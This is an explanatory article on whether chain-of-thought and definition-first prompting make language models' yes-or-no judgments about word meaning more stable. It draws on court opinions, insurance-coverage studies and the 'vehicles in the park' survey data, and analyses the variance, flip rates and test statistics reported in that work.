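# How chain-of-thought reasoning affects the stability of language models' judgments about word meaning

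## Questions about what a word covers, and the steps that can come before the answer

A term-coverage question asks whether a word or phrase applies to a given case, yes or no. Is a skateboard a vehicle? Does pointing a gun at someone "physically restrain" them? Judges and insurers have long had to answer such questions, and some people now put them to large language models. A model's verdict, its final yes or no, often shifts when someone rewords the question without changing its content. An obvious remedy is to have the model take a step before answering, such as reasoning in writing, producing a definition or consulting a dictionary entry. This may steady the verdict, but it may also just move the variation into the added step, leaving the user with a confident justification for an answer that could easily have gone the other way.

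### The landscaper's trampoline

James Snell ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama, and a family hired him to sink their trampoline to ground level. He dug and drained a pit, built retaining walls of concrete block with a wooden cap, and installed the trampoline. A few years later a man sued Snell, alleging that his daughter had fallen off the trampoline and struck her face on the wood. Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered only injuries arising from one listed operation, "Insured performs landscaping", and did not define "landscaping".

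The trial court held that the everyday meaning of "landscaping" did not cover trampolines. On appeal, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Branch (2024), writing for the court, decided the case without ruling on the word's meaning. Snell's insurance application had asked about building recreational equipment, and he had ticked "No". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so that answer was enough to defeat his claim. Judge Kevin Newsom joined the ruling but had already spent many hours on the meaning of "landscaping", and he discussed chatbots in a separate opinion.

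Dictionaries did not settle the question for Newsom. One definition limited landscaping to changing the plant cover, while another included any activity that modifies the visible features of land. Requiring the improvement to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, which seemed to him to count. Requiring an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done to his own yard and considered landscaping. Photographs of Snell's project gave him a gut feeling that it was not landscaping, but he could not state a reason. On a whim, he wondered aloud how ChatGPT would answer, and a law clerk ran the query.

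They first asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and ChatGPT gave a definition broad enough to include paths and fences, and practical as well as aesthetic aims. They then asked the term-coverage question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer began with "Yes". Google's Bard answered that it "depends on how you define the term", and gave a small table in which a broad definition led to yes and a narrow one, about planting and maintaining vegetation, led to no.

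Newsom took this seriously mainly because of the training data. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, from dissertations to comment threads (he cites 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo), so a model's predictions might reflect how ordinary people use a word. A chatbot is also much cheaper than a survey. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, reject the inference and argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly about meaning at all. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, add that a plausible answer probably draws more on what people write *about* words, in dictionaries and online forums, than on how people use them, a distinction missing from Newsom's argument.

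Newsom (2024) returned to the subject that September, in *United States v. Deleon*. According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase. He asked ChatGPT, then Claude, then Claude again. Claude's second answer differed slightly from its first, which unsettled him, so he put the same question to three models ten times each. The wording varied across the thirty answers, but they shared a core, the use of tangible force through a body or a device, and this reassured him.

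He may have taken too much comfort from the agreement. As he pointed out, he had asked for a definition, not a verdict, and agreement on a definition can leave the verdict open. Four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as an example of restraint. That difference could matter a good deal in deciding whether a robber who stood between the cashier and the door had restrained the cashier.

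Rules written for AI systems raise the same question. If a developer's policy forbids help with "weapons", or requires a model to ask before any "irreversible" action, the model has to decide whether pepper spray is a weapon or whether overwriting a draft is irreversible, usually with no judge to check its answer.

### How a model gets to "yes"

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes the user's prompt and any output so far as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model never goes back to change a token. It can write a correction later, but the earlier text remains part of the input.

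Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If the model assigns token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

In an invented example, a model asked whether a canoe is a vehicle gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" rises to about 84%, and at 2 it falls to about 60%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "yes" practically every time. Newsom attributed Claude's two different answers to this effect, since chatbots generally run at a temperature above zero and so, by design, vary somewhat between runs. A clerk of his also tried an OpenAI model at temperature zero and got much the same definition as before.

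At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, even if it assigns nearly equal probabilities to yes and no. If a small rewording lowers the probability of yes from 55% to 45%, the model's answer changes from always yes to always no.

Text in front of the verdict matters because it becomes part of the input from which the model computes the verdict. Call that text *c*. The overall chance of a yes is then a weighted average over all the texts that the model might have produced:

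P(yes | prompt) = Σ P(*c* | prompt) × P(yes | prompt, *c*)

In the canoe example, again with invented numbers, the model writes in six runs out of ten that a vehicle is anything that carries people or goods, and "yes" follows 95% of the time. In the other four it writes that a vehicle has wheels and an engine, and "yes" follows 5% of the time. The overall rate of yes is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%, which is close to a coin toss. Yet a user who sees a single run sees a definition and a conclusion that follows from it, with no sign of doubt, because the uncertainty is in which definition the model samples. A verdict that depends in this way on the sampled line of reasoning shows path dependence.

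### Five procedures

Experimenters and ordinary users can put five different things between the question and the verdict, counting nothing at all as one of them.

| Procedure | Example prompt | What precedes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Is a canoe a vehicle? Answer only yes or no. | No text beyond the question |
| Free chain of thought | Is a canoe a vehicle? Let's think step by step, then answer yes or no. | Whatever reasoning the model produces |
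| Definition-first prompting | Write a definition of "vehicle". Then apply it: is a canoe a vehicle? End with yes or no. | The model's own definition and its application |
| Supplied definition | A vehicle is a means of carrying people or goods. By this definition, is a canoe a vehicle? Answer yes or no. | A definition from outside the model |
| Reasoning model | Is a canoe a vehicle? Answer yes or no. | A long chain of thought that comes from training, with no request for it in the prompt |

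Direct answering is the easiest to study. Purushothama and colleagues turned insurance disputes like Snell's into yes-or-no questions and ended the example prompt with the cue "Final answer is:", so that the first token of the output would be the verdict. They could then read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, adding up the differently capitalized forms of each, without sampling. When the model reasons first, the probability of a yes depends on that reasoning, so a researcher has to run the prompt many times and count the answers. In their study, slight changes of format led to very different conclusions when the model answered directly. More recently, *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes the strongest commercial models as less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, though still capable of implausible yes-or-no answers.

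A chain of thought is text in which the model works toward its verdict before stating it. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Wang and colleagues, which focused mostly on arithmetic. They gave models a few sample problems with the working written out, eight for most of the math tests, and the models then wrote out their own working on new problems. The largest models' scores more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but the gain on the easiest one-step problems was tiny or negative. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea to the earlier "scratchpads" in which Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to get a model to write a chain of thought, without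 any worked examples.

How far this carries over to words is unclear. One of the sample questions from Wei and colleagues asks, yes or no, whether a pear would sink in water. The chain of thought includes the fact that a pear is less dense than water, and that fact settles the answer as no. When the question is whether a canoe is a vehicle, the facts are already known (it floats, it carries people, it has no engine), but a criterion for "vehicle" is missing. A chain of thought can supply one, but no fact about the world makes that criterion correct in the way that a pear's density makes it float.

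Definition-first prompting makes the model write down its criterion for a word before applying it. If the prompt instead supplies the definition, such as a dictionary entry, contract clause or policy text, the model works from the same criterion on every run, but it still has to apply it. One item in the study by Purushothama and colleagues concerns a policy for "Vehicle Damage", which the policy defines as damage to the holder's car or to "car accessories" in or on it. An accident damages a GPS device inside the car. To apply the definition, the model must decide whether the term "car accessories" covers the device.

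Developers train a reasoning model to produce a long chain of thought before it answers anything difficult, so the user doesn't have to ask for one. The training is usually reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, for example by reaching a correct answer. The user types the same prompt as for direct answering, and may see only a summary of the chain or none of it. A user can also combine the procedures, for example by giving a reasoning model a dictionary entry.

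### Explanations that come too late

All five differ from asking for a verdict and then for the reasons. "Is a canoe a vehicle? Answer yes or no, then explain" puts the explanation after the verdict, and because the model writes from left to right, the explanation cannot affect the verdict. Wei and colleagues tested this order on math problems with LaMDA and PaLM, two large models of the time. When the chain of thought came after the answer, the models did about as well as with no chain. Writing only a row of dots before the answer did not help either, so the benefit of a chain of thought seems to have come from its content and not from the extra computation.

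In the *Snell* concurrence, ChatGPT's answer begins with "Yes", followed by sentences about visible features and usability. Those sentences played no part in producing the "Yes", although they read like the reasons for it. Newsom did not record whether he asked his two questions in the same conversation. If he did, ChatGPT's own definition of landscaping was already in the input when it gave the verdict, so the exchange was closer to definition-first prompting than to direct answering. For the same reason, an explanation given after one verdict can influence later verdicts in the same conversation.

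### Two expectations

Reasoning should plausibly make a model's verdicts more stable. "Is a canoe a vehicle?" is underspecified because it could be about everyday speech, traffic law, or a sign at the entrance to a park. A model that answers at once may be responding to incidental phrasing, such as whether "yes" or "no" comes first in the question. A model that first writes out what the question is about and what the word ordinarily means might reach the same answer for every prompt variant (a rewording that leaves the content unchanged). Newsom's thirty definitions, which share a common core, are consistent with this argument.

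Bard's small table fits the opposite expectation, that reasoning makes judgments less stable. Each step of reasoning is also a choice, such as which definition to use or which feature of the case to weigh, and the model may choose differently on the next run. In a borderline case, where competent speakers disagree about whether the word applies, there are reasonable definitions that support each verdict, so the model can reach either one through plausible reasoning. It is also possible that the reasoning doesn't affect the verdict, because something in the prompt that the chain never mentions has already fixed it and the chain only rationalizes it. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the chain suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but they left open what computation actually produced it.

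The two expectations can both be right, because "steady" can mean consistent across different wordings of a question or consistent across repeated runs of the same wording. For example, a model might say yes 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another when it answers directly, but 60% under both when it reasons first. Reasoning would then remove the effect of wording but make the answers to the first wording less consistent from run to run.

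## How stability is measured, and how unstable direct answers are

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the effect of wording from the noise between runs. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and let *p*ᵥ be the chance of a yes when the model receives prompt variant *v*. If someone picks a variant at random and runs it once, then

total variance = mean of *p*ᵥ(1 − *p*ᵥ) + variance of *p*ᵥ across variants

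The mean of *p*ᵥ(1 − *p*ᵥ) measures within-prompt variation, or how much verdicts differ when the same prompt is run repeatedly. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every variant produces yes half the time. It is zero when each variant always produces the same verdict, even if that verdict differs between variants. The variance of *p*ᵥ measures between-prompt variation, or how much the rate of yes differs between variants.

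This example uses invented figures for three wordings of the canoe question. When the model answers directly, its rates of yes answers are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. The products *p*ᵥ(1 − *p*ᵥ) are 0.21, 0.2475 and 0.24, which average 0.2325. The rates average 0.55, and their variance is (0.15² + 0² + 0.15²)/3, or 0.015. So nearly all of the instability is noise between runs. The table compares this case with two possible effects of reasoning on the same model.

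| Invented case | Chance of yes under three wordings | Within-prompt | Between-prompt | Two runs of one wording disagree | Runs of two different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.2325 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning drives the wordings apart | 0.98, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.186 | 7.6% | 63.5% |
| Reasoning brings the wordings together | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.038 | under 0.001 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

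If reasoning makes the model answer consistently within each wording but differently between wordings, a user who asks the same question twice will nearly always get the same answer and will probably take the matter as settled. Someone who uses the third wording will get the opposite answer just as reliably. Direct answering is less misleading in this respect, because repeating the question a few times would show that the answer varies.

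The total variance is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the overall rate of yes answers. If a model answers yes in half of all runs, the total is 0.25 under any procedure, so at that rate anything that lowers the within-prompt part must raise the between-prompt part by the same amount. Both parts can become small only if the overall rate moves close to 0 or 1, as it does in the last row, where it is 96%. This is desirable for a clear case, but less clearly so for a borderline case, where speakers themselves disagree.

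Repeating one prompt measures only how much the answers vary under that prompt. Newsom's thirty queries about "physically restrained" all used the same question, so they could not show whether a different wording would change the answers. High agreement across repeated runs can also hide sensitivity to the prompt in "LLM judges", models that developers use to grade other models' output. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), two judges in production use had test–retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, yet showed severe position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (2024) had already reported that the prompt template significantly affects judges' performance. Even so, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, describe the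 stability of such verdicts under equivalent rewordings as largely unexamined.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves stability. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found that chain of thought lowered their index of inconsistency on average across seven judges. They recommend it, along with a detailed rubric, for judges that score badly on that index. But grading an answer is a different task from deciding whether a canoe is a vehicle, and a rubric supplies the kind of criterion that is missing when a model is asked whether a term covers something.

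### Flip rate, unanimity and distance

Researchers rarely report the two variances. More often they count how many verdicts change.

The flip rate is the share of cases on which the verdict changes between one prompt variant and another. With more than two variants, one can average over all the pairs. If *k* of *n* variants produce a yes, the share of pairs that disagree is

flip rate = *k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

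Nine variants form 36 pairs. If the verdicts split 5–4, 20 of the pairs (56%) disagree, and if they split 8–1, 8 of them (22%) disagree. Tossing a coin for every verdict would give an average flip rate of 50%.

Unanimity is the share of cases on which every variant gets the same verdict. This measure is strict, and becomes stricter as variants are added. If each variant independently has a 95% chance of getting a yes, three variants will all get a yes 86% of the time, but nine will do so only 63% of the time. Unanimity figures from studies with different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable.

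Both measures ignore how strongly the model leaned. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the probabilities themselves. If *P* and *Q* are the model's distributions over the possible answers under two variants, and *M* is their average, the distance is

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = √[ ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*) ]

where each sum runs over the answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the invented example, the wordings at 0.70 and 0.40 lie 0.26 apart, while those at 0.98 and 0.05 lie 0.89 apart. Distance also registers a drop from 95% to 60%, although yes remains the likelier answer throughout.

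### Why reasoning makes measurement expensive

A single query is enough when the model answers directly, but not when it reasons first. The first token is then something like "To" or "Let's", and its probability doesn't measure the model's judgment about canoes. The probability of "yes" at the end of the chain of thought is only the chance of a yes after that particular chain, which in the earlier canoe example was far from the overall rate.

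The number of runs a study needs depends on the precision required. For a rate *p* estimated from *n* runs, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. When the rate is near one half, the 95% margin of error is about ±31 percentage points with ten runs, ±10 with a hundred, and ±5 with four hundred. A study needs roughly 390 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two wordings, such as 55% against 45%.

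Small samples can hide instability or exaggerate the effect of wording. A model that answers no a quarter of the time will still produce ten yeses in a row about 6% of the time. With ten runs of each wording in the direct-answering example, chance alone would roughly double the apparent between-prompt variance, from 0.015 to about 0.03. Researchers can subtract the expected noise, and those who only need an average over many cases can use fewer runs of each. Even so, sampling a hundred chains of thought for each of nine wordings of 138 questions would take 124,200 queries per model, compared with 1,242 for direct answering.

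Setting the temperature to zero only hides the within-prompt variation. In the direct-answering example, it would turn the rates of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 into yes, yes and no. A majority vote over many runs has the same effect.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Purushothama and colleagues ran the widest test of direct answering on questions like Snell's. They took their 138 scenarios from *Predicting Consensus in Legal Document Interpretation*, a 2023 survey by Brandon Waldon, Madigan Brodsky, Megan Ma and Judith Degen, who based the scenarios on 46 real-world insurance situations. Each scenario names a type of coverage, defines it, and describes a loss whose coverage depends on something the definition leaves open, such as what counts as an "accessory" or as "sudden".

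The respondents were more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, recruited through the online panel Prolific. They could answer that the policy covered the claim, that it did not, or that they could not decide. Each scenario received about 30 responses. The majority said the policy covered the claim in 84 scenarios and said it did not in 54.

Purushothama and colleagues put the scenarios to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with at most 70 billion parameters. The open-weight models included Meta's Llama 3 family in four sizes. Several were tested both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. Every prompt told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the contested term, then asked about coverage in one of nine ways. They set the temperature to zero,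 so each model gave one verdict per prompt and any variation was between prompts.

For each model and scenario, a majority of the nine wordings produced the same verdict. The table shows how often each wording produced a different verdict from the majority, out of 2,070 model-scenario combinations.

| Wording | Answer that means "covered" | Times against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 188 |
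| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 275 |
| Is John not covered? | No | 489 |
| Do you agree that "John is covered"? | Yes | 501 |
| Do you agree that "John is not covered"? | No | 1,045 |
| Do you disagree that "John is covered"? | No | 1,256 |
| Do you disagree that "John is not covered"? | Yes | 918 |
| Choose: A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 809 |
| Choose: A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 493 |

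All nine wordings produced the same verdict in 9 of the 2,070 combinations, compared with about 8 expected from coin tosses. The average flip rate, calculated from the published counts, is 47%, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The models weren't behaving randomly, though, and a model's verdicts can look extremely unstable because it keeps producing the same word. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama, with one billion parameters, split 5–4 on 129 of the 138 scenarios. A model that answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question and "A" to every choice would split 5–4 on all 138, because "yes" means "covered" in some wordings and "not covered" in others.

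GPT-4 was more consistent. It reached the same judgment under all nine wordings on only 5 scenarios, but on 63 more only one wording produced a different judgment, and its flip rate was 31%. The researchers also recounted without the four wordings that most often produced a minority judgment, which were both "disagree" questions, "agree that John is not covered", and the choice with "Covered" listed first. On the remaining five wordings, GPT-4 was unanimous on 92 scenarios, or two thirds of the total. All the models together were unanimous about one third of the time, compared with one sixteenth for coin tosses.

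How serious the result is therefore depends on which wordings one thinks a model should handle. Purushothama and colleagues concede that people also find it hard to disagree with a negative statement. The survey's participants saw only one wording, so we can't compare how often people and models change their answers when the wording changes. But a choice between A and B is a simple question. Anyone with a stake in the answer can also try several wordings and keep the one that gives the answer they want, which the paper calls "prompt shopping". For 133 of the 138 scenarios, a litigant could have got GPT-4 to support either side by choosing among the nine wordings.

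The distances measure how far a model's probabilities moved, which a count of flipped verdicts does not. For the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the largest average Jensen-Shannon distance between any wording and the plain "yes or no" question was only 0.09. Yet switching from "agree that John is covered" to "agree that John is not covered" shifted its share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points. Its probability for "covered" under the plain question stayed between 0.21 and 0.48, so it was presumably close to the dividing line on many scenarios, and small changes were enough to flip its verdict. GPT-4 flipped less often than the Llama model, but its probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, and some of its flips went from near certainty in one verdict to near certainty in the other. Its largest average distance was 0.56, for "disagree that John is not covered".

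### Stopped clocks

When asked the plain question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave it on all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. A model that always says "covered" will match the human majority on 61% of these scenarios without using any information about the claim.

A stopped clock can score very well on stability. On the five easier wordings, the one-billion-parameter base Llama was unanimous on 109 scenarios, beating GPT-4's 92. Under the plain question it had said "covered" every single time, and its probabilities had practically no relation to what people thought under any wording. Even the nine cases of full unanimity look less impressive up close. GPT-4 accounts for five and a small Mistral model for one. The other three belong to the instruction-tuned Llama with eight billion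 parameters, which answered "not covered" to all 138 plain questions. (A caption in the paper credits those three to the 70-billion-parameter model, but that model's row already accounts for all 138 scenarios with no unanimous ones.)

To compare the verdicts with people's, the researchers tested how well each model's probability of "covered" minus its probability of "not covered" predicted the share of participants who said "covered". They reported *R*², the fraction of the variation in human responses that a straight-line fit explains. GPT-4 had the highest *R*², 0.60, with the plain question, but its *R*² fell as low as 0.07 when the wording changed. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27 even with its most favorable wording.

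With a cutoff fitted to the human data, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority's verdict 83% of the time. In one case it missed, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her work in, the tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of participants agreed.

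These comparisons call for some caution because the models and the survey participants answered different questions. The models had to consider how ordinary speakers would understand a term, whereas participants were asked whether they thought the policy covered the claim, and could answer "can't decide". The survey data was also available before most of the models finished training, and Purushothama and colleagues could not rule out that some were trained on it. That would tend to make the models look better than they are, which makes an *R*² of 0.60 less impressive.

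The study is only a baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning, because the cue "Final answer is:" prompts an immediate answer, none of the 15 models was a reasoning model, and the version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023. The researchers suggest that their results may understate what models can do, and in a 2026 follow-up with Dawson Petersen, two of them found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned. One response from an older model hints at what can go wrong when a model writes more than a short answer. While checking the base 70-billion-parameter Llama's output by hand, the researchers found a response about a water leak that first answers no, because the damage took several hours, and then yes, because the damage was sudden.

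### Two thousand paraphrases

Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), used far fewer cases and far more wordings of each. He took five contract scenarios from David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who had argued that language models can help courts find ordinary meaning. He then had Claude 3.5 generate 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found considerable sensitivity to the prompt across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

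Two thousand wordings show the whole spread of a model's answers to one question, while nine give only a rough idea of it. But five scenarios are too few to show how common the problem is. Machine paraphrasing also gives less control over what changes. Claude reworded the scenario, the question and the term being interpreted, sometimes substantially. If a paraphrase replaces "landscaping" with "yard work", the question may have changed enough that a different verdict is correct, but the between-prompt variance still counts it as instability. Fixed templates largely avoid this and make it possible to identify which change flipped the verdict.

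Choi measured instability by the relative probability of the two possible answers. That measure suits direct answering, and Purushothama and colleagues mention no condition in which his models reasoned first. The spread he found is therefore best read as further evidence about the instability of direct answers.

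## Making the model define the word first

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's direct answers with those it gave after defining the word. Defining the word first made the model's judgments slightly more extreme but no closer to people's. The model is long out of date, and the paper's statistics support less than they seem to.

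### Twenty-five candidate vehicles

In 1958 the philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park and asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Legal theorists have argued about the example ever since. Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar, asked Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to answer yes or no to whether each of 25 objects is a vehicle. Engel and McAdams used his results as their benchmark.

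| Share of people who said yes | Objects |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | truck (97%), car and bus (95%), automobile, ambulance and "vehicle" itself (93%) |
| 65–90% | golf cart (88%), moped (82%), helicopter (78%), carriage (75%), airplane (74%), bicycle (67%), World War II truck (66%) |
| 40–55% | wheelchair (51%), canoe (45%) |
| 15–35% | skateboard (32%), toy car and life raft (30%), stroller (26%), drone (19%), roller skates and pogo stick (15%) |
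| Under 10% | zip line (9.6%), baby carrier (8%), crutches (5%) |

About 7% of respondents denied that a vehicle is a vehicle, presumably because they weren't paying attention. So a few points at either end of the scale are probably noise.

The sample also looks much smaller than reported. Engel and McAdams say that 2,835 people answered, but all 25 percentages are whole multiples of 1/73 (truck is 71/73, canoe is 33/73 and crutches are 4/73), which suggests that only 73 people judged each object. According to one of their footnotes, Tobia split the 2,835 among four methods (one group worked from a dictionary definition, for example). That would leave about 700 per method. Tobia's experiments also covered words other than "vehicle", which may explain the rest of the difference. With 73 respondents, the margin of error for the canoe is about ±11 percentage points, compared with ±2 for 2,835,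 so we can't tell from this survey whether people are more willing to call a wheelchair a vehicle than to call a canoe one.

Scholars also disagree about what such a survey measures. Lee and Mouritsen, who look for ordinary meaning by searching large collections of text, argue in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that Tobia's survey answers do not establish a baseline truth. Engel and McAdams agree that a survey is only indirect evidence of how people understand a word, but point out that other methods have ranked the candidate vehicles in much the same order.

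### Four prompts

Engel and McAdams chose the weaker of the two OpenAI models then available. They wanted a spread of answers that they could compare with the spread among people, and they worried that GPT-4 would give the same answer every time, even in close cases. They ran each prompt 100 times per object at a temperature of 1, so that the share of yes answers would estimate the model's probability of answering yes.

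The first prompt was Tobia's question, asked directly. The model answered yes all 100 times for each of 11 objects, including the bicycle and the airplane, and no every time for the zip line, the baby carrier and the crutches. It also classified wheelchairs, toy cars and drones as vehicles more than 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

The second prompt asked the model first to define "vehicle" and then to answer yes or no, given that definition, to whether the object was one. Engel and McAdams call this a chain-of-thought prompt. The number of objects that always got a yes rose from 11 to 12, and they describe the model as "even more opinionated" than before.

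In the other two prompts, the model had to estimate how many of 2,835 participants had said yes, instead of giving its own verdict. In the first, it answered with a percentage. Its answers ranged from 0 to 100 for the same object, so the averages bunched near the middle, even for clear cases. Engel and McAdams suspected that numbers were the problem, since language models are trained on ordinary language. In the other prompt, they replaced the percentage with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". This worked best, although the model still overestimated how many people would accept toy cars, drones and roller skates.

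| Prompt | What the model had to produce | p-value against people's answers | Largest gap, in objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes or no | .0054 | 12 |
| Definition first | A definition, then yes or no | .0018 | 13 |
| Prediction, number | Percentage of people saying yes | .0019 | 13 |
| Prediction, words | One of seven phrases | .2798 | 7 |

The last column is a reconstruction from the p-values, and it makes the effect of the definition look much smaller.

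### What the p-values measure

The p-values come from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which asks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. One set here is people's 25 percentages and the other is the model's. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of objects whose rate of yes is *x* or lower. The test finds the cutoff at which the two shares are furthest apart:

*D* = maxₓ | *F*people(*x*) − *F*model(*x*) |

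With 25 objects in each set, *D* can only be a multiple of 1/25. The published p-value for direct answering (.0054) fits a gap of 12 objects, and the one for definition-first prompting (.0018) fits a gap of 13, so the threefold drop in p-value corresponds to a difference of one object.

Most of that gap comes from objects that the model always called vehicles and most people did too, rather than from borderline cases. No object got a yes from more than 97% of people, while the model said yes every time to 11 objects under the first prompt and 12 under the second. At a cutoff of 98%, the two sets therefore differ by at least 11 or 12 objects. A gap of 11 is enough for a p-value of about .015, so these objects largely explain why the model failed the test.

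A model that always gave the majority's verdict on every object would do worse than any of the four prompts. It would always say yes to 14 objects, for a gap of 14 and a p-value of about .0006. This low score makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people divide, as Engel and McAdams wanted to do. Someone who wants a reliable verdict might be happy with a model that gives more one-sided answers.

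The test result also doesn't depend on which object has which percentage. Suppose a model called crutches vehicles 97% of the time and trucks 5% of the time, and reversed the rest of the list in the same way. It would have the same 25 percentages as people, attached to different objects, and the test would show a perfect match. The winning prompt passed even though its average for the drone was about 76%, against 19% of people. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the two distributions are the same, and they call for more testing. They tried four prompts on one word and kept the one that fit, so it would need to do well on a second word before anyone relied on it.

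### What happened to stability

The experiment gives only weak evidence about within-prompt variation. One more object got a unanimous yes, which could easily be luck. An object with a 99% chance of a yes on each run will get 100 yeses in a row about 37% of the time.

These results don't show how much judgments vary between prompts, because each method had only one wording. Testing whether writing a definition makes the model less sensitive to phrasing would require running the same set of prompt variants with and without the definition step. The nine insurance wordings that Purushothama and colleagues used would be a good start. The first two prompts also differ in more than the added definition, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. In the first, the model is asked for its "assessment", whereas in the second it is told that there are two related questions and asked whether it would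 "classify" the object as a vehicle.

In two later prompts from the same study, the model had to estimate, on the seven-phrase scale, how many people would say that an object counted as a vehicle in the 1950s. The first prompt described people of that era answering the question. The second described people today who first reflect on the general scope of the word in the 1950s and then apply it to the object. With the second prompt, the estimate for the drone fell from 41% to about 22%. Estimates also fell for golf carts, helicopters and mopeds, but rose for canoes, bicycles, carriages and World War II trucks.

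The model did not write a definition in either case. Engel and McAdams told it to give no explanations, so the definition existed only in the story about the imagined participants. The second prompt also warned that meanings change and suggested reasoning by analogy for objects that didn't exist yet, which may explain some of the shift. Still, the verdicts moved in both directions even though the model had no written criterion to apply. Some of the change in verdicts under a definition-first prompt may therefore come from the instructions.

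### One canoe, three definitions

When the model did write definitions, they differed from run to run. Engel and McAdams quote five. In one, a vehicle is a "movable object" designed to transport people or goods. In another it is a "machine" designed or used for that purpose, and in a third it is a "mechanical device" used for transportation, "typically on roads or other designated routes". All three are plausible dictionary definitions. The table shows the results of applying them by hand to three objects on which people disagreed.

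| Definition | Canoe (45% of people said yes) | Skateboard (32%) | Stroller (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movable object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine | No | Yes, if wheels and axles make a machine | Yes, if wheels and axles make a machine |
| Mechanical device, typically on roads | No | Yes, if wheels and axles are mechanical enough | Yes, if wheels and axles are mechanical enough |

The verdict on the canoe depends on which definition the model happens to write. A canoe carries people and goods, so it meets the first definition. But it isn't a machine in any everyday sense, so it fails the other two. The mention of roads matters less, because "typically" allows exceptions. If the model follows its own definitions, its verdict will show path dependence, as in the earlier invented example.

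For the skateboard and the stroller, the verdict depends on what counts as a machine. If wheels and axles are enough, both objects pass all three definitions, so the model consistently answers yes whichever definition it uses, though roughly 70% of people disagree. If a machine needs a motor, both objects are in the same position as the canoe. Defining "vehicle" this way still leaves the model to decide what counts as a machine, without a definition of that word.

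A truck qualifies under any of these definitions, so variation among them doesn't change the answer in the clearest cases. Definition-first prompting also adds little in those cases, since the model's direct answers about trucks were already yes every time.

Following a definition can lead a model to a wrong answer when its immediate answer would have been right. The broadest definition of "vehicle" covers a baby carrier, which is a movable object designed to transport a person. Yet 92% of people say that a baby carrier is not a vehicle, and GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with them in all 100 direct answers.

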